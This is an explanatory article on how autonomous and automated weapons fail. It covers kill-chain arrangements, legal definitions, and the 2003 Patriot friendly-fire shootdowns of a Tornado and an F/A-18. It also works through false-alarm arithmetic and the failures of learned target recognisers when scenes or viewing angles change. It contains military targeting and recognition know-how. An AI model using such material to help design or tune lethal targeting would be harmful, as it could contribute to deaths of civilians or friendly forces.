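# How autonomous weapons fail in human-machine teams and swarms, and how the causes are traced

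## What are the ways of deploying autonomous weapons, and what counts as a failure?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades. Warships carry rapid-fire guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would have only seconds to react, and several ground-based air-defence systems have an automatic mode for the same reason. Newer kinds include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, and small drones with software that recognises vehicles or people in camera images. Developers usually build this software by training a machine-learning model on many example images instead of writing out rules. However, an autonomous weapon does not need to use AI. Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer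 robots'?* (2026), notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI, and that some military drones have no autonomy over force because a remote operator makes every decision to use it.

Automated weapons have killed people whom nobody meant to attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries of Patriot, a highly automated air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The soldiers at the consoles and their equipment formed a human-machine team, in which people and machines share the work of finding, identifying and attacking targets. An explanation of such an accident has to start with how that work was divided.

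### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "kill chain" or "detect-to-engage" sequence. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), engineers automated this sequence piece by piece, covering the tracking of possible targets, the ranking of targets, the timing of fire and the final homing. The US military eventually fielded weapons that could perform every function of an engagement autonomously.

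In a hypothetical case, an army sends an armed drone with a thermal camera to destroy a self-propelled howitzer (a large gun on tracks) beside a farm road.

The first step is detection, in which the camera registers a warm patch against cool ground. Software then links the patch from one frame to the next and opens a track, a running record of the object's position, motion and supposed identity. Identification establishes what the object is and whose it is. An aircraft can answer a radio query from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which labels the aircraft friendly if the answer is correct. Ground vehicles seldom carry an equivalent, so identification here depends on shape, heat, location and whatever else people know about the area.

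The decision to attack is a separate step, because a correctly identified howitzer may still be an unlawful target at that moment. As Anews explains, the law of war requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, so somebody has to ask whether a family is in the farmhouse. The next step is the strike, in which the drone flies to the howitzer and detonates. The last is damage assessment, in which a person or a sensor checks what the drone hit and whether another attack is necessary. A mistake here can send a second drone at a burning wreck with rescuers around it.

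| Arrangement | Detection and tracking | Identification | Decision | Strike | Damage assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Software, often with a person watching the video | Software suggests, a person confirms | A person approves each attack | A person or software steers | A person |
| Human on the loop | Software | Software | Software, unless a person stops it in time | Software steers | A person, if the link holds |
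| Human out of the loop | Software | Software | Software, within limits that people set before launch | Software steers | Nobody during the attack; other sensors afterwards |
| Last-mile autonomy | A person finds the target, then software holds the track | A person | A person | Software steers the final approach | A person, often through another drone |
| Swarm | The weapons pool their tracks | The weapons pool their labels, with or without a person's check | Varies: a person may approve each target or only the mission | The weapons divide the targets among themselves | Surviving weapons may report and attack again |

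With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. Software may have done everything up to that point, so the operator sees a box labeled "howitzer" on a screen and a request for approval. The operator's judgment is then limited by what the screen shows and how much time there is to question it.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator hesitates, the attack goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not.

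Once the human is out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack after launch. People decide beforehand where the drone may fly and for how long, and they specify what it may attack in a target profile. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, defines a target profile in *Target profiles* (2020) as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. It calls such profiles a technical necessity for any weapon that finds and strikes targets independently. In the farm case, the profile might be "tracked vehicle, long barrel, warm engine, inside this square". The commander knows this description but not which howitzer the drone will hit or at what minute.

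Last-mile autonomy means that a person picks the target and software steers the weapon through the final approach. Its main advantage is resistance to jamming, since the radio link to a small drone tends to fail close to the ground and close to the enemy. For example, the operator marks a howitzer on the video, the software locks on, and the drone completes the flight even if the link drops. But in those last seconds, nobody may be able to correct the lock if it shifts from the howitzer to the tractor beside it. If the software loses the howitzer altogether and locks on to another object, it has in practice selected a target.

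A swarm is a set of many weapons that coordinate with one another and are directed by a commander as a group. It can operate under any of the forms of human control above. Thirty drones might each wait for an operator's approval, or one officer might approve a mission against an artillery battery and let software allocate the drones. In the second case, the officer authorizes attacks without reviewing each one.

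These labels depend on how a weapon is used as well as on the machine itself. The U.S. government (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous under the American definitions. If the operator instead sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself, it counts as autonomous. The label can also change in flight. If an enemy jams the link to a drone under live supervision, the drone continues unsupervised unless its designers have made it abort or turn back.

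### Definitions in law and policy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Weapons with a human in the loop are therefore semi-autonomous, and last-mile drones generally are too. The legal scholar Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an "operator" as a person, so a human must make any assessment reserved to the operator. The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing, senior-level review, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

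The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation and guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its description, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensor data match a generalised target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This definition and the Pentagon's agree on most modern systems but differ on borderline cases such as mines, which the ICRC has described as rudimentary autonomous weapons and the Pentagon excludes from its directive.

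Both definitions depend on who selects the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats a machine's capacity to select targets as the core of the concept, because it separates autonomous weapons from software that only informs a human decision and from weapons that use force against a target a person chose in advance.

In November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, formally endorsed a shared characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The conference created no binding rule, and states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

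According to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair of the treaty's group of governmental experts told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the wording by consensus on 4 September. The wording describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. The Greek technology site InfoCom observed in *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that a single system may comprise "one or more" weapons working together. A swarm can therefore count as one system. 日本時事新聞 adds that the characterisation excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides both the specific target and the timing.

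That exclusion probably takes most last-mile drones out of the category. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), stated that a weapon could still qualify when a person had set the parameters of its targets. The case is harder when an operator draws a box around three vehicles and orders an attack on any one of them, because the operator has done more than set parameters but has not chosen a specific target. Under the American definitions, the three vehicles might count as a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

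In a working paper before the September session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft characterisation workable and urged states not to narrow it. After the session, the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had substantially diluted the text in the session's last hours (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

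### What counts as a failure

The text that negotiators deleted from the final September report included references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). These properties bear directly on failure. Directive 3000.09 already had a broader vocabulary for failure. Its 2012 glossary treats a failure as any loss of intended function, or any inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes it lists include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a weapon can fail in this sense even when every component is intact.

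Engineers distinguish between a failure's mode, mechanism, cause and effect. Suppose the drone's thermal camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture. The frozen picture is the failure mode, the way in which the camera fails. The mechanism is the physical process behind the failure, in this case vibration cracking a solder joint. The cause is that the manufacturer skipped the vibration test on that batch. The effect is that the software steers by an old picture and the drone hits the farmhouse. A jammed navigation receiver could have produced the same effect, and an overheated chip could have frozen the same camera, so investigators cannot tell from the ruined farmhouse alone which fault occurred.

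In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, work out how each failure would affect the whole system, and rank the failures by severity and likelihood so that they can fix the worst first.

For the people on the ground, what matters is the outcome of the attack, and here four cases need different treatment.

One kind of failure is an unintended engagement, in which the weapon attacks a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. This can happen if the recogniser labels a tractor as a howitzer, or if the target profile is too broad. If the profile is "large warm vehicle", for example, a drone that strikes a bus has followed its instructions, and the error lies with whoever wrote or approved the profile.

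The weapon may instead fail to attack the right thing. In air defence this can be as deadly as a mistaken attack, because a missile that isn't intercepted can kill people. Designers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a district contains 10 howitzers and 2,000 farm vehicles, and the recognition software flags 95% of the howitzers but also wrongly flags 1% of the farm vehicles. On average it will flag 9.5 howitzers and 20 farm vehicles, so about two in three flags will be wrong. If the designers require stronger evidence for a flag, the software might catch only 70% of howitzers but wrongly flag just 0.1% of farm vehicles. It would then flag 7 howitzers and 2 farm vehicles on average, and miss 3 howitzers. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever civilian objects greatly outnumber military ones. At the first setting, a human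 in the loop could refuse the requests to attack the 20 farm vehicles, whereas with the human out of the loop the weapon could attack up to 20 of them.

Losing control of the vehicle is a different problem, because it can happen without any error about the target. A drone whose navigation fails may crash on its own side's troops or come down in a neighbouring country. Weapons without computers have also failed this way. In 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it.

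Finally, a weapon may work as designed for an unlawful purpose. Suppose that a militia loads a profile that matches any person in a certain district, and the drones kill whoever they find there. The killings are a grave wrong, but the drones have not malfunctioned, so the inquiry belongs to prosecutors rather than engineers. This case differs from that of the bus because the militia intended the deaths, whereas the officer with the careless profile did not mean to hit a bus. People remain responsible in both cases. According to 日本時事新聞, the text that states endorsed in November says that this responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine.

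### Where the evidence comes from

Accident inquiries give the fullest account of a single failure because investigators can read the system's logs, question the crew and order tests on the equipment. Armed forces tend to publish these inquiries when their own or allied personnel have died. The best-known ones concern older automated air defences such as Patriot, which classified radar tracks by rules that engineers had written. The findings about crews, procedures and time pressure apply to newer weapons better than the findings about software.

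Testers can count errors in field tests because they know what every object on the range is. But they also choose the weather, the targets and the behaviour of the mock enemy, and war may match none of these. Experiments allow even finer control, since researchers can give volunteers deliberately wrong advice from a simulated machine, or feed altered images to a recogniser, and measure what changes. The volunteers are often students and nobody dies if they make a mistake, which limits how far the measured rates apply to a crew under fire.

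Wreckage from a battlefield can show which camera, processor and radio a weapon carried, and sometimes which software. Finding a processor capable of target recognition does not prove that this function was on during the attack, and the debris holds no record of what an operator saw or approved. Public reporting also does not always establish how far people were involved in an individual strike, according to Anews. Activists told AP that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts but not widely deployed.

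Most failures that armed forces classify never become public. Outsiders therefore see a small sample, biased towards accidents that killed allies and weapons that fell into enemy hands, and they do not know the total number of attacks. They can often establish that a certain kind of failure has occurred and how, but they cannot calculate its frequency from public records.

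## How does a sensor or identification error become an attack?

Many unintended engagements begin with an error made before anyone decides to fire. Before that decision, a computer turns sensor readings into a track and labels it, and the operator may see little more than the label. The best public evidence on such errors concerns the Patriot missile system, whose software labelled tracks by fixed rules. A drone that follows objects in camera images goes through similar stages, but a trained model usually assigns the labels.

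### From echo to track

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and records the echoes. The delay before an echo returns gives the object's distance. Radio waves travel 300 km in a millisecond, so an echo that arrives after 0.2 milliseconds has made a 60 km round trip from an object 30 km away. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and height. Birds, hills, rain and electrical noise also produce signals, so the software discards all signals below a set strength, including some faint echoes from real targets.

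The software opens a track when several successive echoes fit the path of one moving object. From then on it repeats a short cycle. It predicts where the object will be at the next look, searches near that point, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. If the software predicts a distance of 40.0 km, the radar measures 40.4 km and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 40.2 km. Raising the gain reduces the track's lag when an aircraft turns, but also makes the track follow more of the noise in the measurements.

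When the echoes stop, perhaps because of a hill or jamming, the software usually extends the track along its last known course for a while. The symbol on the screen may look much the same, even though the data behind it is stale. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 km in 20 seconds, so if it turns during that time, the symbol may be several kilometres from the aircraft. Two aircraft flying close together can also return what looks like one echo. When they separate, the software has to assign the old track and its label to one of them, and it may pick the wrong one.

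Prediction also depends on an accurate clock. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, Army investigators blamed the failure on a timing error that grew during long continuous operation and made the tracking of incoming missiles less precise.

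The opposite problem is a false track, in which the system follows an object that isn't there. Requiring several consistent echoes screens out most random noise, but it gives little protection against regularly repeating interference, because the false echoes can line up like those from a moving object.

### Merging tracks and attaching labels

Each radar covers only part of the sky, so air defences try to combine tracks from many radars. Software converts the tracks to a common coordinate system and clock, then compares their positions, speeds and headings. If two tracks agree closely enough, the software treats them as one object.

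Small errors in position or timing can lead to identification errors. A radar misaligned by one degree places an aircraft 100 km away about 1.7 km to one side, and a report that arrives four seconds late adds another kilometre for a fast jet. If the software only matches reports that agree closely, it may show one aircraft as two, and the second copy may lack the friendly label. If it allows larger differences, it can merge a friendly aircraft and a hostile one into a single track with a single label.

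A combat system can mix up its records of aircraft even when it has their positions right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Ding describes one reconstruction in which the ship's Aegis combat system automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, a number that another American ship had entered, and then matched 4474 to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received data on a descending aircraft, while the airliner was climbing. Ding also gives a rival explanation, that the crew mistook falling distance for falling altitude.

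The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance in Iraq. It judged that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although the military tended to assume that its systems routinely shared and matched tracks. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

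A track's label can come from a rule about how the object moves, a flight plan, a person or IFF. A correct IFF answer from an aircraft's transponder is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no answer, the object may be an enemy missile, a civilian aircraft that cannot answer military codes, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The station sending the query may also lack the right codes.

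Coalition aircraft in Iraq used several identification friend or foe (IFF) modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and received no response. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

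The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of contributory factors identified by the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board considered that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

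The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to that base. Planners had written those procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Other jets on the same approach had probably also come close to meeting the criteria for classification as a missile, and a working IFF would have protected them.

The Board concluded that ZG710's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings recommended a challenge-and-response check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail.

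The battery on the ground had a second IFF problem. Its Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. But Mode 1 would have saved the Tornado only if the aircraft's transponder could still answer in that mode, which a complete power failure would have prevented.

The missing codes may have resulted from the battery's isolation. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without full links to other units. The Board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

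The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, a habit that can turn into automation bias. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a narrower account from US Central Command, whose officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and said that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British findings are consistent with this account, but they also explain why one failed transponder was enough to get the aircraft shot down.

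### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Within about two days, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 near Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, although a pilot he quotes in a note said one radar was lost.

The identification error here occurred in the aircraft. A pilot whose instruments warn of a radar lock has seconds to react and may be unable to tell whose radar it is. American pilots had already received many such warnings from Patriots. The National Interest's *Fact*, drawing on the air-war historian Benjamin Lambeth, describes allied crews who had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the airborne radar controllers to break a Patriot's lock. The battery mistakenly tracked the aircraft and the pilot mistakenly responded by attacking friendly troops, although the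 Patriot had not fired.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, reconstructed the events, which depended on the system's two operating modes: semi-automatic, with a human in the loop, and automatic, with a human on the loop.

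*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, units began to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready, which gave commanders time for a second look. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no missile there, found the F/A-18 instead.

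The accounts of this event do not fully agree. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. In that account a person made the final decision, whereas in Hawley's a person triggered the launch unintentionally. According to Central Command's summary, in a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and a coordination centre labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Hawley instead describes a false track, which he attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars.

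These two descriptions of the track can both be partly right if the jet helped to create the false track. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, proposed a way for this to happen. Suppose two Patriot radars in the same mode track one aircraft. The second radar's pulse also bounces off the aircraft and may reach the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo. The first radar's software then interprets it as an echo from something farther away. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, gives the extra path as

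dL = c·dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the time difference between the pulses and dR is the difference in the distances they travel. The software halves the path to obtain a distance, so the false object, or "ghost", appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. In Postol's example the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. That corresponds to 30 km of travel and puts the ghost 15 km behind the aircraft on the same line of sight. If the aircraft were 15 km from the radar and 9 km up, its ghost would be 30 km away and 18 km up.

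The ghost moves with the aircraft. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, its height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. A rule that identifies missiles by their trajectory would then classify it as one. Postol had to estimate where the batteries stood, and he acknowledges in his title that he was guessing, but Hawley's attribution to interference supports his explanation. So does the recollection of a reporter embedded with Patriot units, in an article also held in the AI Incident Database. He described "spurious targets" that sometimes did not exist and were sometimes friendly aircraft.

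NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had told the command centre of an incoming missile. Two reports are stronger evidence than one only if they could go wrong separately. If the batteries' radars were interfering with each other in this way, the interference could have caused both reports, and the second would be weaker corroboration of the first.

Ghosts explain only one of the three incidents. Ding notes that they played no part in the loss of the Tornado or the attack by the F-16. He puts more weight on the Patriot's well-known difficulty in telling friend from foe. Misidentification has continued in later systems. In 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

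### Why most alarms can be false

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, or 25%. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The counts most likely differ because Ding includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot tracked the aircraft but did not fire on it.

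Either figure makes the system seem very inaccurate, but the error rate is much lower when measured against all coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Both measures are correct, and they differ because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

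A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose an air-defence network holds 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and its classifier is right 95% of the time on hostile and friendly tracks alike. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 hostile tracks. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 friendly ones, which comes to 49.5. That makes 59 alarms, and only 16% of them are true. In the notation of probability theory,

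P(hostile | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

An operator who knows that the classifier is "95% accurate" may take every alarm to be 95% certain. That would be correct if half of 1,000 tracks were hostile, since the classifier would then flag 475 hostile tracks and 25 friendly ones. But the share of alarms that are correct changes with the mix of objects in the sky, even when the classifier stays the same. The Defense Science Board reported 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile in Iraq. At that ratio, this classifier would produce about 200 false alarms for every real missile. The Patriot performed far better than that but still fired on two friendly aircraft.

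A second check can remove most false alarms, but only if it adds new evidence. Suppose that 95% of the wrongly flagged friendly tracks answer an IFF query correctly and that no hostile track does. The false alarms fall from 49.5 to about 2.5, so 79% of the remaining alarms are true. When the Patriot crew queried the Tornado's track and got no reply, the silence seemed to confirm that the track was a missile. But the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for that classification, so the crew in effect counted one broken transponder twice. The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification.

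### Where to set the threshold

A classifier usually gives each track a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some friendly aircraft score high because they fly like missiles, and some missiles score low because the radar has only a partial view of them. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold separates them perfectly. The table compares three thresholds on the same 1,000 tracks, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width.

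| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged | Hostile tracks missed | Friendly tracks flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 198 | 5% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| High | 7.6 | 2.4 | 5 | 61% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high removes nine in ten false alarms but increases missed threats almost fivefold. Only better sensors or additional evidence can reduce both errors, by separating threats from non-threats more clearly.

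How many false alarms a defender should accept depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, and a mistaken shot would kill two, as with the Tornado. If an alarm has a 16% chance of being true, holding fire would lose an average of 0.16 × 28, or about 4.5 lives, while firing would lose 0.84 × 2, or about 1.7. Firing is the better choice even though the alarm is probably false. Holding fire would be better if an average missile would kill fewer than about ten people. The comparison assumes that every interceptor hits and that the crew cannot wait for more evidence. A short wait would probably have prevented the mistaken shot at the Tornado.

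Defenders under heavy missile attack therefore have good reason to accept more false alarms. Many of the tracks are hostile, so each alarm is more likely to be true, and there is little time to examine each one. Hawley criticizes the way the Army used automatic mode but considers a high level of automation necessary against large salvos of ballistic missiles, because operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces.

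Those settings suited a different war. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The mismatch was worst for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley counted 11 engagements. In ten, the Patriot labeled the target a ballistic missile, and nine of those labels were correct. In the other, it labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it fits the Board of Inquiry's finding that the criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq.

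After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to request authorisation, so the order effectively made the Patriot unusable. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

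The Army later made the firing mode depend on the type of target. According to Brookings, its air-defence manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This gives people more control where friendly aircraft are at risk. But if the software again mislabels a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, the crew would typically engage it in automatic mode.

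## Why do learned target recognisers fail outside their training conditions?

The Patriot labelled the Tornado a missile using criteria that engineers had written, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry could read them and judge them too broad. A learned recogniser has no written criteria. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the recogniser to fit example images, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers which features of a vehicle matter. Evidence on how such models fail comes mostly from laboratory tests on public image collections, while figures on their performance in war come mainly from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers.

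### From labelled images to a score

Suppose developers want a model that tells howitzers, tanks and trucks apart. They collect thousands of images, and people label each one. The model computes a score for every label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1. If an image scores 4 for howitzer, 1 for tank and 0 for truck, then

p(howitzer) = exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.94

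The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the fraction that the correct label received. If the image shows a howitzer, the penalty is about 0.07. If it shows a truck, the penalty is about 4.1. The program changes each number in the model slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

Training reinforces a recogniser's use of any feature that accompanies the label. If the army photographed all its howitzers on the same gravel range, using the long barrel to identify them would reduce training error, but so would using the gravel.

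*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting one collection of images at random, then training the model on one part and testing it on the other. A good test score shows that the model has done more than memorise individual images. But both parts come from the same cameras, places and days, so the score predicts performance only in similar conditions. The test includes almost no distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data in use.

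### New ground and new angles

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint, Shaya (2026) measured how a change of scene affects vehicle recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are pictures of the ground built from radar echoes that an aircraft collects along its path. The images came from ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of about 97,000 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image-recognition network, on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland.

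The network identified the correct vehicle in 96.8% of held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% of images from the new scenes. Random guessing would give 2.5%. Shaya then repeated the training with parts of every image blanked out.

| Visible part of the image | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only, vehicle blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
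| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network still named the vehicle correctly three times in four when the vehicle was missing from the picture, because something in the surrounding ground indicated its type. This cue was misleading in the new scenes, and accuracy rose by 8 points when Shaya removed it.

However, the background explains only part of the loss. The network that saw only the square around each vehicle still lost 64 points when the scene changed. Some of that loss may also come from the ground, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle filled only about 45. The rest suggests that what the network had learned about the vehicles did not carry over to the new scene either.

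*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection, reported a similar fall. According to figures Shaya quotes from it, a ConvNeXt network scored 96.0% on the standard test and 16.5% after the change of scene. The second test also used far fewer training images, so the scene may not explain the whole difference. *ATRNet-STAR* reported finding no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle.

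Recognisers trained on military vehicles have the same weakness. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types that American defence agencies released in the 1990s, has been the main benchmark for radar recognition for over 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it, and still scored 73.3% when Shaya blanked out everything except a thin frame of ground at the edge of each image. Researchers have known about this flaw since 2004, but it can't be detected from a score near 99% on MSTAR.

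The viewing angle matters about as much as the ground. A radar pointed steeply down receives echoes from different surfaces of a truck than one pointed at a shallow angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, notes that even fairly small changes of angle can alter which parts of a target reflect most strongly. Shaya used images taken at four downward angles, training networks on some of the angles and testing them on the others, with 230 training images per vehicle type each time. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

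Small drones usually carry cameras instead of imaging radar, and the published evidence on infrared cameras shows a similar problem. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes detectors that rely on patterns specific to one dataset and often degrade severely on another. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists terrain, time of day, flight altitude, viewpoint, sensor and weather among the differences between infrared drone datasets.

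Some errors in bad conditions occur even without distribution shift. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested a detector on images from the same collection it had trained on. The detector performed worst on very small targets, in built-up scenes and where the target was about as warm as its surroundings. In such images the sensor has recorded little that separates the target from the background, and retraining cannot supply the missing information.

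### Objects missing from the training set

A standard classifier assigns every object one of the labels it was trained on. If developers train it only on howitzers, tanks and trucks, it will label a combine harvester as one of the three. Objects that are rare in the training data cause a milder form of the same problem. In the thermal study, the detector did worse on medium-sized targets than their size would suggest, probably because such targets made up at most 1% of the labelled examples.

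Military developers cannot easily fill gaps in their training data. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on recognising military targets in thermal video, attributes the lack of large labelled infrared datasets to confidentiality. An army may also have thousands of pictures of a vehicle taken from overhead and almost none from the side.

Shaya tested how such a partly filled library affects errors. The network trained on images of 40 vehicle types from 15 degrees, and on images of 30 of those types from 60 degrees as well. When no type had training images from 60 degrees, accuracy at that angle was 22.4%. Adding them for 30 types cut accuracy on the other ten to 9.0%, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. Shaya attributes this to the network treating the steep view as a cue for those 30 types, because every training image from 60 degrees showed one of them.

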